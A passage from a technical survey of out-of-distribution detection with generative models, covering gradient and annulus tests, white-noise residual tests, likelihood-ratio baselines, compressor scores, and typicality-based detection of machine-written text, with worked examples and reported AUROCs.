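However, a small gradient can be atypical. For the standard Gaussian, the gradient of the log-density is −x, so its length is about √d for samples and zero at the origin. A test that flagged only large gradients would rank the origin as the most typical point.

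Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, tested the gradient score on photographs altered by noise, blur or contrast changes, with their subjects unchanged. The log-likelihood detected noise well but was high for blurred and recoloured images. The gradient score failed on noise but did much better on blur and colour changes.

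They therefore combined the log-likelihood and the gradient by expressing each as a distance from its training average, in standard deviations, and adding the two distances. Over 19 kinds of corruption of CIFAR-10, Glow's average AUROC was 0.58 for the log-likelihood, 0.42 for the gradient and 0.69 for the combination. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, the figures were 0.36, 0.51 and 0.65. With the combined score, a flow they designed to model only the fine detail of an image reached 0.75 and 0.72 on the two datasets. Computing the gradient requires a backward pass through the network for every image, which makes the test slower and increases its memory use.

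In the two-scale Gaussian, the gradient has a length of about 111 for faint patches and 28 for strong ones. For the point at 0.60d it is 171, so this outlier can be detected from its gradient even though its log-likelihood is average. The combined score is about 2.0 for every inlier and 2.4 for this point. But noise patches of scale 1 score only 1.8, so they again look more ordinary than any inlier. This happens because the combined score adds two distances from an average, and no inlier is near the average. Density estimates of the same two statistics would flag both kinds of outlier.

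Even with those estimates, a test would pass a patch in which every coordinate equals 1/2. The patch's squared radius is exactly d/4, so it lies on the faint sphere. The source's density depends only on distance from the origin, so the patch has the same log-likelihood and gradient length as ordinary faint noise. Yet the source produces only noise, never anything close to a uniform patch. To detect the difference, a test has to measure how the coordinates relate to one another.

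## Turning one test point into a sequence that can be tested

A test point has one log-likelihood but d coordinates. If a map turned every inlier into a sequence of d independent draws from one distribution, averages over the sequence would concentrate, even if the inliers' log-likelihoods vary widely. To test a point, we could apply the map and check whether the result looks like such a sequence. Wang and colleagues note that such a map exists for any distribution with a density, even if the data have no natural order in time.

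### The annulus test

A normalizing flow is trained to be such a map, sending inliers to a standard Gaussian. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) uses this to test single images, as a baseline for its own method. Inliers should land near the Gaussian shell, the sphere of radius √d, so the score is the distance from the transformed point z to that sphere. Later papers call this the annulus method.

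With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the annulus test had an AUROC of 0.74 for SVHN (house numbers), 0.23 for CelebA and 0.12 for ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels. Flagging low likelihood gave 0.08, 0.76 and 0.94 for the same three sets. The annulus test therefore did much better on SVHN but much worse on the other two sets.

Nalisnick and colleagues adapted the test to batches in 2019 and set the threshold with the same bootstrap as in their typicality test. The table gives the share of outlier batches that each test flagged under Glow.

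| Training set | Outliers | Annulus, M = 2 | Annulus, M = 10 | Annulus, M = 25 | Typicality, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
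| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

The annulus test flagged almost every pair of NotMNIST letters, most of which the typicality test missed. But it never flagged a batch of MNIST digits, while it wrongly flagged 1% to 3% of clothing batches. The digits were probably closer to the sphere than the clothing was.

### Imperfect and perfect maps

Even inliers often land away from the sphere. For CIFAR-10 images the radius should be close to 55.4, but Choi and colleagues found that their Glow models mapped CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images to shells with mean radii between 42 and 54. An outlier that lands between the inliers and the sphere then looks more typical than the inliers. ImageNet photographs, which had an AUROC of 0.12, usually landed closer to the sphere than CIFAR-10 photographs did.

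The map can also treat outliers much as it treats inliers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn local pixel correlations and generic transformations that are not specific to the training set. Changing the design of the flow's layers made the flow learn more about the content of the images and improved detection.

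Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) later repeated the test in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*. They limited how strongly each layer of Glow could rescale its input and added shifted and mirrored images to the training data. Their inliers landed near the expected radius. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the annulus test now had an AUROC of 0.85 for CelebA, 0.84 for TinyImageNet and about 0.90 for photographs of bedrooms, living rooms and towers. These results support the explanation that a poor map caused the earlier failures, but the retest did not include SVHN, one of the hardest cases in 2019.

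In the retest, the score did little better than chance (AUROC 0.51) on one kind of adversarial image, a photograph with small changes chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. Osada and colleagues split the 3,072 coordinates of z into blocks of 2,688 and 384. Compared with ordinary photographs, the adversarial images had larger values in the larger block and slightly smaller values in the other, and these differences cancelled in the total length of z. As an extreme example, a point with one coordinate of 55.4 and 3,071 zeros lies on the sphere, but a Gaussian draw practically never looks like it.

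Their own test keeps all the coordinates. It maps an image to z and back and measures how far the result is from the original. In exact arithmetic this distance would be zero, but rounding errors grow where the map is steep. The average AUROC was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.80 on TinyImageNet. A penalty for distance from the shell raised these figures to 0.96 and 0.97, although the researchers tuned its strength on two of the outlier sets.

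A map that turns the data into an exact standard Gaussian can still make outliers look typical. For example, the two-scale Gaussian has noise patches of scale 1/2 or 2. We can map it to a standard Gaussian by keeping each patch's direction and changing only its distance from the origin, while preserving the ranking of distances. The patches with scale 1/2 then fill the inner half of the Gaussian shell, and those with scale 2 fill the outer half. The wide gap between the two groups shrinks to a very narrow range of radii at the median, 55.42.

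Outliers of scale 1 lie in that gap, so they all land in the sliver, closer to the sphere than 99% of inliers, and the annulus test ranks them as almost perfectly ordinary. The flow's volume term would distinguish them from inliers, because it is about −980 nats for these outliers and close to either +2,129 or −2,129 nats for every inlier. Nalisnick and colleagues explained their results similarly, suggesting that the typicality test may use information in the volume term that the annulus test does not have.

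### Residuals and white noise

Wang and colleagues thought that turning images into IID sequences might be unreasonable to ask of a model trained on a limited number of images. They looked for weaker properties that are easier to achieve and still testable. If the coordinates have mean zero and variance one, every IID sequence is a martingale difference sequence, and every martingale difference sequence is white noise:

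- **Martingale difference**: given all the earlier coordinates, the expected value of the next one is zero. The running sum is then a martingale.
- **White noise**: no two coordinates are correlated.

The two-scale patches, rescaled to variance one, show that a martingale difference sequence need not be IID. Each value is equally likely to be positive or negative regardless of the earlier values, but values of large magnitude tend to occur together. White noise can be even more predictable. For example, if a is a standard Gaussian draw, then a and (a² − 1)/√2 are uncorrelated, but the first determines the second.

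A model that predicts each coordinate from the earlier ones can produce such sequences. The residual is the actual value minus the predicted mean, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across inliers:

R_t = ( x_t − E[x_t | x₁, …, x_(t−1)] ) / σ_t

If the predictions are right, inlier residuals form a martingale difference sequence and are therefore white noise. Wang and colleagues took the predictions from the autoregressive networks in their comparison. They also tried the best linear prediction from the earlier coordinates, which requires only the covariances between pixel values and also gives white-noise residuals for inliers. In a third version, they subtracted a variational autoencoder's reconstruction from each image and applied the linear prediction to the remainder.

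The residuals depend only on the mean of each prediction, whereas the likelihood depends on its whole distribution. Wang and colleagues therefore expect a test on residuals to be less affected by estimation error.

### The Box–Pierce statistic

The test looks for correlations within the residuals of one image, using a statistic that Box and Pierce introduced in 1970 for time series. For a lag l, the autocorrelation estimate r_l is the average product of residuals l places apart:

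r_l = ( R₁R_(1+l) + … + R_(d−l)R_d ) / (d − l)

The Box–Pierce statistic adds up the squares of these estimates for lags 1 to L:

Q = d ( r₁² + … + r_L² )

A large Q is evidence that the image is an outlier. For IID Gaussian residuals, each r_l has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, so each term of Q averages about 1. When L is small compared with d, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with mean L and standard deviation √(2L), whatever d is. But if an outlier's residuals have a true correlation ρ at some lag, that lag contributes about dρ². A correlation of 0.1 contributes about 31 with 3,072 coordinates and 123 with 12,288.

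This contrast also holds when the residuals are a martingale difference sequence rather than fully independent. Given everything before position t + l, R_t is fixed and R_(t+l) has expected value zero, so the product R_t R_(t+l) also has expected value zero. The sum of these products is therefore a martingale, and r_l still shrinks as 1/√d if the residuals' fourth moments are bounded. So r_l concentrates within a single test point even when that point's log-likelihood does not.

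A sequence can be white noise across inliers even though Q grows with d for every one of them. This happens if neighbouring coordinates have a correlation of 0.4 in half the inliers and −0.4 in the other half, because the correlations cancel across inliers but not within each one. A good autoregressive model would infer the sign of the correlation from the first few coordinates and remove the correlation from the rest. A linear model could not, so the linear version of the test has a weaker theoretical basis.

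Wang and colleagues describe an outlier that the annulus test misses. The first two residuals are the coordinates of a random point on a circle of radius √2, and this pair repeats to the end of the sequence. The average squared residual is exactly 1, so the sequence lies on the Gaussian shell. But residuals two places apart are identical, so r₂ is about 1 and Q is at least about d.

The test also rejects the uniform patch from the previous section, whose coordinates all equal 1/2. The two-scale source has no linear correlations, so its linear residuals are the rescaled pixel values. Each lag contributes about 42 to Q for the uniform patch, compared with an average of 3.5 for strong inliers and 0.014 for faint ones. Outliers of scale 1 contribute about 0.2 per lag and pass the test, because their coordinates are uncorrelated.

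### Results on the standard image sets

The table gives the AUROC of the white noise test for single images.

| Inliers | Outliers | Autoregressive network | Linear | Autoencoder (64) and linear | Autoencoder (512) and linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
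| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

No value is below 0.5, and the test beats the two-sided likelihood test in 20 of the 24 comparisons. The largest exception is TinyImageNet against SVHN under the autoregressive network, where the two-sided test reached 0.93.

A further experiment tested a smaller autoregressive network, trained on CIFAR-10, against ten outlier sets. On images of a single colour, the one-sided likelihood test had an AUROC of 0.09 and the white noise test had 1.00. On MNIST digits, the AUROCs were 0.00 and 0.98. The white noise test's lowest AUROC was 0.77, on traffic signs.

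Pictures of the residuals show what the test detects. The outlines of faces were easier to see in the residuals of CelebA images when the network was trained on CIFAR-10 than when it was trained on CelebA. Inlier residuals also had some visible structure, which the researchers attribute to estimation error.

The linear model does better than the autoregressive network on every SVHN comparison. One plausible reason is that a deep network adapts its predictions to each image. Neighbouring pixels in house numbers are easy to predict, so the network may remove much of the correlation that the linear model leaves.

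### Vertical lags as prior knowledge

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used only the 12 lags that are multiples of 96, up to 1,200, because a pixel and the one directly below it are 96 places apart in a 32 × 32 colour image stored row by row. They reasoned that unexplained structure in a photograph would show up at fixed spatial offsets, while other lags would mostly add noise.

Using fewer lags can make an outlier much easier to detect. Suppose an outlier's residuals have a correlation of 0.1 one row apart and no other correlation, which adds about 31 to Q. With 12 lags, Q has a mean of about 15 and a standard deviation of about 6 for IID residuals, so the outlier is about five standard deviations above that mean. With all 1,200 lags, the mean is about 1,520 and the standard deviation about 63, so the same outlier is about half a standard deviation above the mean.

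The choice of lags is an assumption about outliers, since inlier residuals are uncorrelated at every lag if the model is correct. Wang and colleagues checked this assumption on the residuals of SVHN images and found that the autocorrelations peaked at multiples of 96. But outliers whose residuals are correlated only between horizontal neighbours would mostly go undetected. A correlation of 0.4 between neighbours would add about 490 to Q at lag 3, but the test excludes that lag.

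The researchers wanted to explain earlier failures rather than build the best possible detector, and they accept that outlier tests may have to be designed for particular problems.

### What the image benchmarks measure

The linear version has an AUROC of at least 0.90 on five of the six pairs, although it uses only covariances between pixel values and has no representation of objects. The standard pairs therefore differ in low-level statistics, and a high AUROC on them is poor evidence that a method recognizes unfamiliar content.

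To reduce these differences, Wang and colleagues kept CIFAR-10 as inliers and took outliers from CIFAR-100, which has the same origin, but removed its vehicles and all its animals except insects. They also made three synthetic sets with BigGAN, an image generator. In each set, the outliers were images from two ImageNet classes, such as buses and vending machines, and the inliers were generated blends halfway between the two classes.

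| Outliers | Low likelihood, autoregressive | White noise, autoregressive | Low likelihood, autoencoder (64) | White noise, autoencoder (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, non-overlapping classes | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Sea snakes and electric rays | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Buses and vending machines | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Elephants and magpies | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

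On CIFAR-100, the linear test fell to 0.60, close to the autoregressive network's 0.58, but the versions with an autoencoder reached 0.84 and 0.80. An autoencoder trained on animals and vehicles probably reconstructs other objects less well and leaves more structure in the residuals. Wang and colleagues conclude that such models can distinguish sets with different content even when the sets receive similar likelihoods. On the synthetic sets, the white noise test had no consistent advantage, and flagging low likelihood sometimes worked better.

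Low-level differences can still matter in practice. Wang and colleagues mention that technical differences between X-ray images from different hospitals can affect a diagnostic model. They recommend the linear test as a first check because it is easy to implement and never did worse than guessing on the standard pairs.

### Other tests on the transformed coordinates

Another approach checks whether the coordinates of z have the right distribution. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) compares several such tests on single noise vectors for a diffusion model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test most clearly separated Gaussian draws from vectors that had led to failed images. The comparison was about image generation, so it does not show how well the test detects outlier photographs.

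Tests of values and tests of correlation detect different faults. Sorting the coordinates of a Gaussian draw from smallest to largest keeps their values and the vector's length the same but makes neighbours almost equal. Only a test that depends on order can detect this. Independent coordinates of +1 or −1 have the right length and no correlation, but a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would reject them.

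Bomatter and colleagues apply goodness-of-fit tests to images by running a flow-matching model backwards, from the image to the noise. With a perfect model, the noise vectors follow a standard Gaussian if and only if the images come from the training distribution. This equivalence is between distributions, so a single image from a different distribution can still map to a vector that looks like an ordinary Gaussian draw. For example, the rank-preserving map of the two-scale Gaussian sends each outlier of scale 1 to a vector with a random direction and the median length, and ordinary goodness-of-fit tests would accept that vector.

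## Comparing a point's likelihood with a baseline of its own

One-sided and two-sided likelihood tests compare every point with the same fixed number. Ordinary photographs differ in surprisal by thousands of bits, mostly because some are easier to predict than others, so no single number suits them all. Another kind of test gives each point its own baseline b(x), which is low for points that are easy to predict and high for points that are hard to predict, and subtracts it from the surprisal:

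S(x) = −log p(x) − b(x)

A high score counts as evidence that x is an outlier. In the main tests of this kind for images, b(x) is the surprisal of x under a second distribution r, so the score is the log-likelihood ratio log( r(x)/p(x) ).

### Each baseline implies a kind of outlier

Suppose inliers have density p and outliers have density r, and both are known. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the test that flags points where r(x)/p(x) exceeds some threshold k catches the largest possible share of outliers for its false positive rate.

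To prove this, let A be the region this test flags, and let B be any other region with the same false positive rate. Then the points only in A and those only in B have the same total probability under p. Under r, the points only in A have at least k times that probability, and those only in B have at most k times that probability. So A catches at least as many outliers as B.

When r is uniform, the test reduces to Bishop's threshold rule, so that rule is best for outliers spread evenly over the whole space. For stored images, such outliers are pure static, with every value from 0 to 255 equally likely at every coordinate. A different baseline gives the best test for a different kind of outlier. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe Bishop's 1994 paper as the earliest likelihood-ratio approach to novelty detection they know of.

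The right baseline can even reverse Bishop's rule, so that the test flags points with high likelihood as outliers. In the earlier example, the inliers follow a standard Gaussian with 3,072 coordinates and the outliers have half the variance. If r is the outliers' own density, the score is (d/2) log 2 − |x|²/2, which, like the likelihood, is highest at the origin. Outliers score 297 nats on average and inliers −471, with standard deviations of 20 and 39 nats, so practically every outlier scores above every inlier.

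A ratio also does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Changing units or applying a nonlinear transformation multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, which cancels. A threshold on p(x) alone does depend on the coordinates, because a distribution that is uniform in one set is generally not uniform in another.

### What the subtraction cancels

The average log-likelihood of outliers contains their entropy H(Q), which is why simple images can outscore inliers. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that this term cancels in a ratio. For outliers with distribution Q, the average score is

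E_Q[S(x)] = D(Q‖p) − D(Q‖r)

The outliers' average score is therefore high if the baseline fits them much better than the model does. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem expect the method to work when the model is good and the baseline fits the outliers at least about as well as it fits the inliers. The cancellation applies only to averages, so it does not determine how much the scores of individual inliers and outliers overlap.

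If p is exactly right, the probability that a single inlier scores k bits or more is at most 2^(−k). For example, at most one inlier in 1,000 scores 10 bits or more. This follows from Markov's inequality, because the expected value of r(x)/p(x) over inliers is a sum (or integral) of r and so is at most one. The bound holds for any number of coordinates, even if the point's log-likelihood does not concentrate.

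The two-scale source, which produces noise patches of scale 1/2 or 2, shows how much a suitable baseline can help. Let b(x) be the surprisal of a patch under the Gaussian whose scale fits that patch best. The surprisals of faint and strong inliers differ by 4,259 nats on average, but subtracting b(x) gives both groups an average score of about 1.2 nats, and their scores rarely exceed 5. Patches of scale 1 score about 978 nats, and the outliers with exactly average likelihood, which the two-sided test missed, score about 794. Because the scale is chosen separately for each patch, b(x) is not quite the surprisal under a single distribution, but correcting for this would change the scores by only a few nats.

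A compressor can detect the patch in which every coordinate equals 1/2, but the Gaussian baseline still cannot, since it too depends only on distance from the origin. If the source's values are stored to the nearest sixteenth, the model gives this patch a surprisal of about 15,500 bits, as it does for ordinary faint noise. A compressor uses far fewer bits because it can store one value and an instruction to repeat it, so the score is very high.

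### A model of perturbed data

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, met the problem while identifying bacteria from DNA. A classifier trained on known bacteria will also receive sequences from unknown ones and may confidently assign them to a known class. Ren and colleagues trained a network to predict each letter of a sequence from the letters before it, using ten classes discovered before 2011. They tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016, with sequences of 250 letters. Flagging sequences with low likelihood gave an AUROC of only 0.63. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of letters that were G or C, a crude property that unrelated bacteria can share.

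They assume that an input has a background part, such as the overall mix of letters or the empty area around an object, and an independent part that is specific to the inliers. To model the background alone, they train a second network of the same design on damaged copies of the training data. In each copy, they replace a random share of the values, usually 10% to 20%, with other values. The score, with the sign used here, is

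S(x) = log p_perturbed(x) − log p(x)

If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

For the DNA sequences, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.76. It rose from 0.09 to 0.99 with FashionMNIST as inliers and MNIST as outliers, and from 0.10 to 0.93 with CIFAR-10 as inliers and SVHN as outliers. On the FashionMNIST pair, an image's log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels, and pixel-by-pixel maps showed that most of the log-likelihood came from the black background.

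The method makes some assumptions about outliers. Ren and colleagues chose the share of replaced values using other outlier sets, such as NotMNIST letters and greyscale CIFAR-10 images, though they report that artificial outliers can be used instead.

The outliers implied by the lemma are damaged inliers, but house numbers are not damaged photographs, and digits are not damaged clothes. As a comparison method, Ren and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish clean from damaged inliers. The log-odds of an ideal classifier would equal the same log-likelihood ratio, up to a constant. Yet on FashionMNIST against MNIST, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.46. Two estimates of the same ratio can evidently disagree on images unlike their training data, so the lemma alone does not explain why the density models did so well.

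Wang and colleagues tested this baseline in 2020 with CIFAR-10 as inliers. With an autoregressive network, the AUROC was 0.89 on CelebA and 0.79 on SVHN, but only 0.04 on images of a single colour. This failure makes sense because the baseline model is trained on images in which one value in ten is random, so it can never predict the next value with near certainty, even in a single-colour image. The ordinary model can, so it assigns the image a much higher likelihood than the baseline does, and the test scores the image as a strong inlier. With a variational autoencoder, the AUROC was 0.96 on SVHN but 0.00 on pure static, which should have been among the easiest outliers to detect. Wang and colleagues suspect that the method is sensitive to errors in the model.

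### A general image compressor

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, use a baseline that needs no training. They compress the image without loss, in a format such as PNG, JPEG2000 or FLIF, and subtract the compressed length L(x) from the surprisal:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A compressor that uses L(x) bits for an image implicitly assigns it a probability of 2^(−L(x)), so this score is also a log-likelihood ratio. The outliers implied by the ratio are images that a general-purpose format can store in few bits.

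The idea came from a strong correlation between log-likelihood and compressed length. For models trained on CIFAR-10, it was between −0.90 and −0.96 across 12 image sets. In a controlled test, Serrà and colleagues averaged static over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose at each step. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports that simpler images also get higher likelihoods in rectified flow, a newer method closely related to flow matching.

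The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as inliers and FLIF as the compressor.

| Outliers | Low likelihood, Glow | Compressor ratio, Glow | Low likelihood, PixelCNN++ | Compressor ratio, PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| SVHN | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| CelebA | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
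| Static | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The last row affects how to read the others, because Serrà and colleagues used training images as their inliers. Under Glow, the ratio ranked new CIFAR-10 images as more suspicious than training images in 62% of pairs. Much of the apparent success on CIFAR-100 may therefore come from the difference between training images and new ones. With PixelCNN++, which shows almost no such difference, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 is close to chance.

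The result can also depend heavily on the compressor. For FashionMNIST against MNIST under Glow, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.84 with PNG and 0.49 with JPEG2000. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, however, JPEG2000 did best, at 0.97, and PNG worst, at 0.79.

Serrà and colleagues mention zero as a natural threshold, since the score is positive when the compressor encodes the image in fewer bits than the model. The 2^(−k) bound supports this choice with respect to false positives. But if a model compresses images of house numbers better than PNG does, those images score below zero and pass the test, even when they score higher than the inliers. The reported AUROCs are unaffected because they depend only on how the scores rank the images.

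### Where the compressor ratio fell below 0.5

Wang and colleagues included the compressor ratio in their 2020 comparison, this time with new images as inliers. The table gives the ratio's AUROC for the standard pairs, the CIFAR-100 classes that do not overlap with CIFAR-10, and one of the synthetic sets.

| Inliers | Outliers | Autoregressive network | Autoencoder, 64-dimensional code | Autoencoder, 512-dimensional code |
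|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, non-overlapping | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Generated blends | Buses and vending machines | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

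The ratio works very well with CelebA as inliers, but its AUROC falls below 0.5 in three cases, which means that the model's saving over the compressor was usually larger for the outlier than for the inlier. In two of these cases, flagging low likelihood without a baseline did better, with AUROCs of 0.64 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA and 0.61 for the buses and vending machines.

Wang and colleagues found that the compressor needed slightly more bits for the outliers, buses and vending machines, than for the inliers. The method is meant to correct for outliers that are simpler than the inliers, so here the correction pushed the scores in the wrong direction. On average over the standard pairs, the white noise test ranked slightly above the compressor ratio for every type of model.

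### A model of general images

The third baseline is a density model trained on a broad collection of images. Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures of all kinds, and the score

S(x) = log p_general(x) − log p(x)

As Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem summarize the work, low-level features dominate the likelihoods of convolutional networks, the usual kind of network for images. A general model learns those features too, so they should largely cancel in the comparison. But the tester needs a large set of other images as well as the inliers.

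In theory, this baseline has the advantage of limiting how widely inlier scores vary. Suppose images from the inlier distribution make up one part in 10,000 of the general distribution. Then the general density is at least p(x)/10,000 at every point, so no point can score below −13.3 bits. By the earlier bound, at most one inlier in 1,000 scores 10 bits or more. So with exact densities, nearly all inliers would score within a band about 23 bits wide, however many coordinates they have and however widely their log-likelihoods vary.

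Trained models are not nearly exact enough for this. In the 2018 experiments, Glow's average surprisal was 0.078 bits per dimension higher on new CIFAR-10 images than on its training images. That is about 240 bits per image, ten times the width of the band. So the spread of the scores depends largely on how much the two models' errors cancel.

### A baseline from the language model itself

With text, a second model is unnecessary. Before each token, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so we can calculate the conditional entropy h_t and the conditional variance v_t of the surprisal. The baseline for a text of n tokens is the sum of its conditional entropies, and dividing by the standard deviation puts texts of different kinds on one scale:

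Z(x) = ( −log p(x) − (h₁ + … + h_n) ) / √(v₁ + … + v_n)

The inliers here are texts that the model itself generates. The AEP for language models that Mudireddy and colleagues proved supports this score and uses the same reference value. The Neyman–Pearson lemma does not support it, because the sum of the conditional entropies need not be the surprisal of x under any distribution.

Suppose a model writes two kinds of text, each 1,000 tokens long. In legal boilerplate, each next token has two options, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The conditional entropy is 0.47 bits and the standard deviation of the surprisal is 0.95 bits. In a parts list, one token has probability 1/2 and 64 others share the rest equally, so each token has a surprisal of 1 or 7 bits. The conditional entropy is 4 bits and the standard deviation is 3 bits. The table adds a third text, boilerplate by another writer who chose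 the less likely token 200 times instead of about 100.

| Text | Sum of conditional entropies (bits) | Standard deviation (bits) | Surprisal (bits) | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate from the model, 105 unlikely tokens | 469 | 30 | 485 | 0.5 |
| Parts list from the model, 510 unlikely tokens | 4,000 | 95 | 4,060 | 0.6 |
| Boilerplate from another writer, 200 unlikely tokens | 469 | 30 | 786 | 10.5 |

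If the model generates both kinds of text equally often, the average surprisal is about 2,200 bits, far from the surprisal of either of its own texts. A two-sided test on the surprisal would rank the other writer's text as the most ordinary of the three. The standardized score clearly identifies that text as the outlier.

Mudireddy and colleagues checked the result on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. In the examples they plot, which run up to 10,240 tokens for Llama, the surprisal of a generated text stayed within two standard deviations of its baseline. Under Llama, a magazine article and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro both had a surprisal several standard deviations above the baseline. The test therefore checks whether one particular model wrote a text, since a text from another model fails just as a human one does. They show only selected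 examples and report no error rates over a large set of texts.

The proposed threshold is three standard deviations. A Chebyshev bound would limit the share of the model's own texts above it to 1/9, but the informal argument for the bound has a gap. A model could write random tokens until Z exceeds 3 and then write only full stops, each with probability 1. Random fluctuations eventually carry Z past any fixed level, so given enough tokens, almost every text would end up above the threshold. Real models are unlikely to behave like this, but the bound needs a condition that rules it out.

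A text's surprisal can also fall below the baseline. For an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, Llama's conditional entropies averaged only 0.11 bits, and the surprisal was several standard deviations below that. Mudireddy and colleagues conclude that the model had memorized the passage. The excerpt almost always follows the model's most probable token, more consistently than a sampled text would. Even if each correct token had a probability of 0.99, sampling from the model would reproduce 1,000 tokens in a row only about four times in 100,000.

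### Locally typical sampling

In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) apply the same comparison to generating text. Searching for the most probable text often gives poor results. In a machine translation study they cite, the most probable output was usually the empty string, much as blank images have the highest likelihood under image models. They propose that people choose words whose surprisal is close to the surprisal a listener would expect from the context. At each step, their method ranks tokens by how close their surprisal is to this expected value, the conditional entropy. It keeps the closest tokens until they hold a chosen share of the probability, then samples from them.

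In summarization and story writing, the generated text was competitive in quality with text from two standard sampling methods and consistently had less degenerate repetition. This is indirect evidence that conditional entropy is a sensible reference value for human text.

The criterion is stricter than equipartition, which allows individual tokens to be far from their conditional entropy if the differences average out. The two can conflict. In the boilerplate example, the likely token is 0.3 bits from the conditional entropy and the unlikely one is 2.9 bits away, so a locally typical sampler that keeps 90% of the probability would choose the likely token every time. After 1,000 tokens, Z would be −10.5. So Z stays near zero only if the score uses the probabilities from which the text was sampled. Mudireddy and colleagues sampled from the 100 most probable tokens at each step, so they calculated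 the conditional entropies from the same 100.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text use this shift. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) is based on the observation that machines tend to choose tokens with high model probability more consistently than people do. To compute its score, the "conditional probability curvature", it subtracts the conditional mean from a passage's log-likelihood and divides the result by the conditional standard deviation. If one model supplies all the probabilities, this score is −Z. The detector flags a passage as machine-written when the score is above a threshold.

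An earlier detector, DetectGPT, estimated a similar quantity by rewriting each passage many times and comparing the likelihoods. *Fast-DetectGPT* samples alternative tokens at each position while keeping the preceding text fixed. The alternatives are then independent, which makes the mean and variance easy to calculate and the detector 340 times as fast as DetectGPT. The reported AUROC was 0.99 when the detector used the model that wrote the text, and 0.93 when it used a substitute. These are the developers' own results from 2023, so they are a poor guide to how well the detector works on text from 2026 models.

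Commercial providers often reveal the probabilities of only a few top tokens, which is not enough to calculate a conditional entropy. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the rest of the distribution and passes the result to *Fast-DetectGPT*. In its example, the three most probable tokens after "President" have probabilities of 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11. The conditional entropy would be 2.8 bits if ten other tokens shared the remaining 0.28 equally, and 5.6 bits if 10,000 did. The baseline can therefore depend heavily on the estimate of the unseen part.

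### Repetition that the model learns to expect

A baseline that adapts to each text can adapt to an outlier too. Suppose a text repeats one sentence over and over, and at each step the model gives probability 1 − ε to the token that continues the loop and ε to one alternative. If the text stays in the loop for n tokens, then

Z = −√( nε/(1 − ε) )

For small ε, the quantity under the root is roughly the number of times the model would have been expected to leave the loop.

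For the earlier source that repeats its last symbol with probability 0.9, ε stays at 0.1 throughout a run of identical symbols, so Z reaches −3 after 81 symbols and a two-sided test on Z catches the loop. But a language model usually assigns higher probability to each repetition of a passage. If ε falls to 0.001, the surprisal and the conditional entropy are both close to zero, and 1,000 tokens of repetition bring Z only to −1. Z is negative in both cases, so a test that flags only high values never catches the loop.

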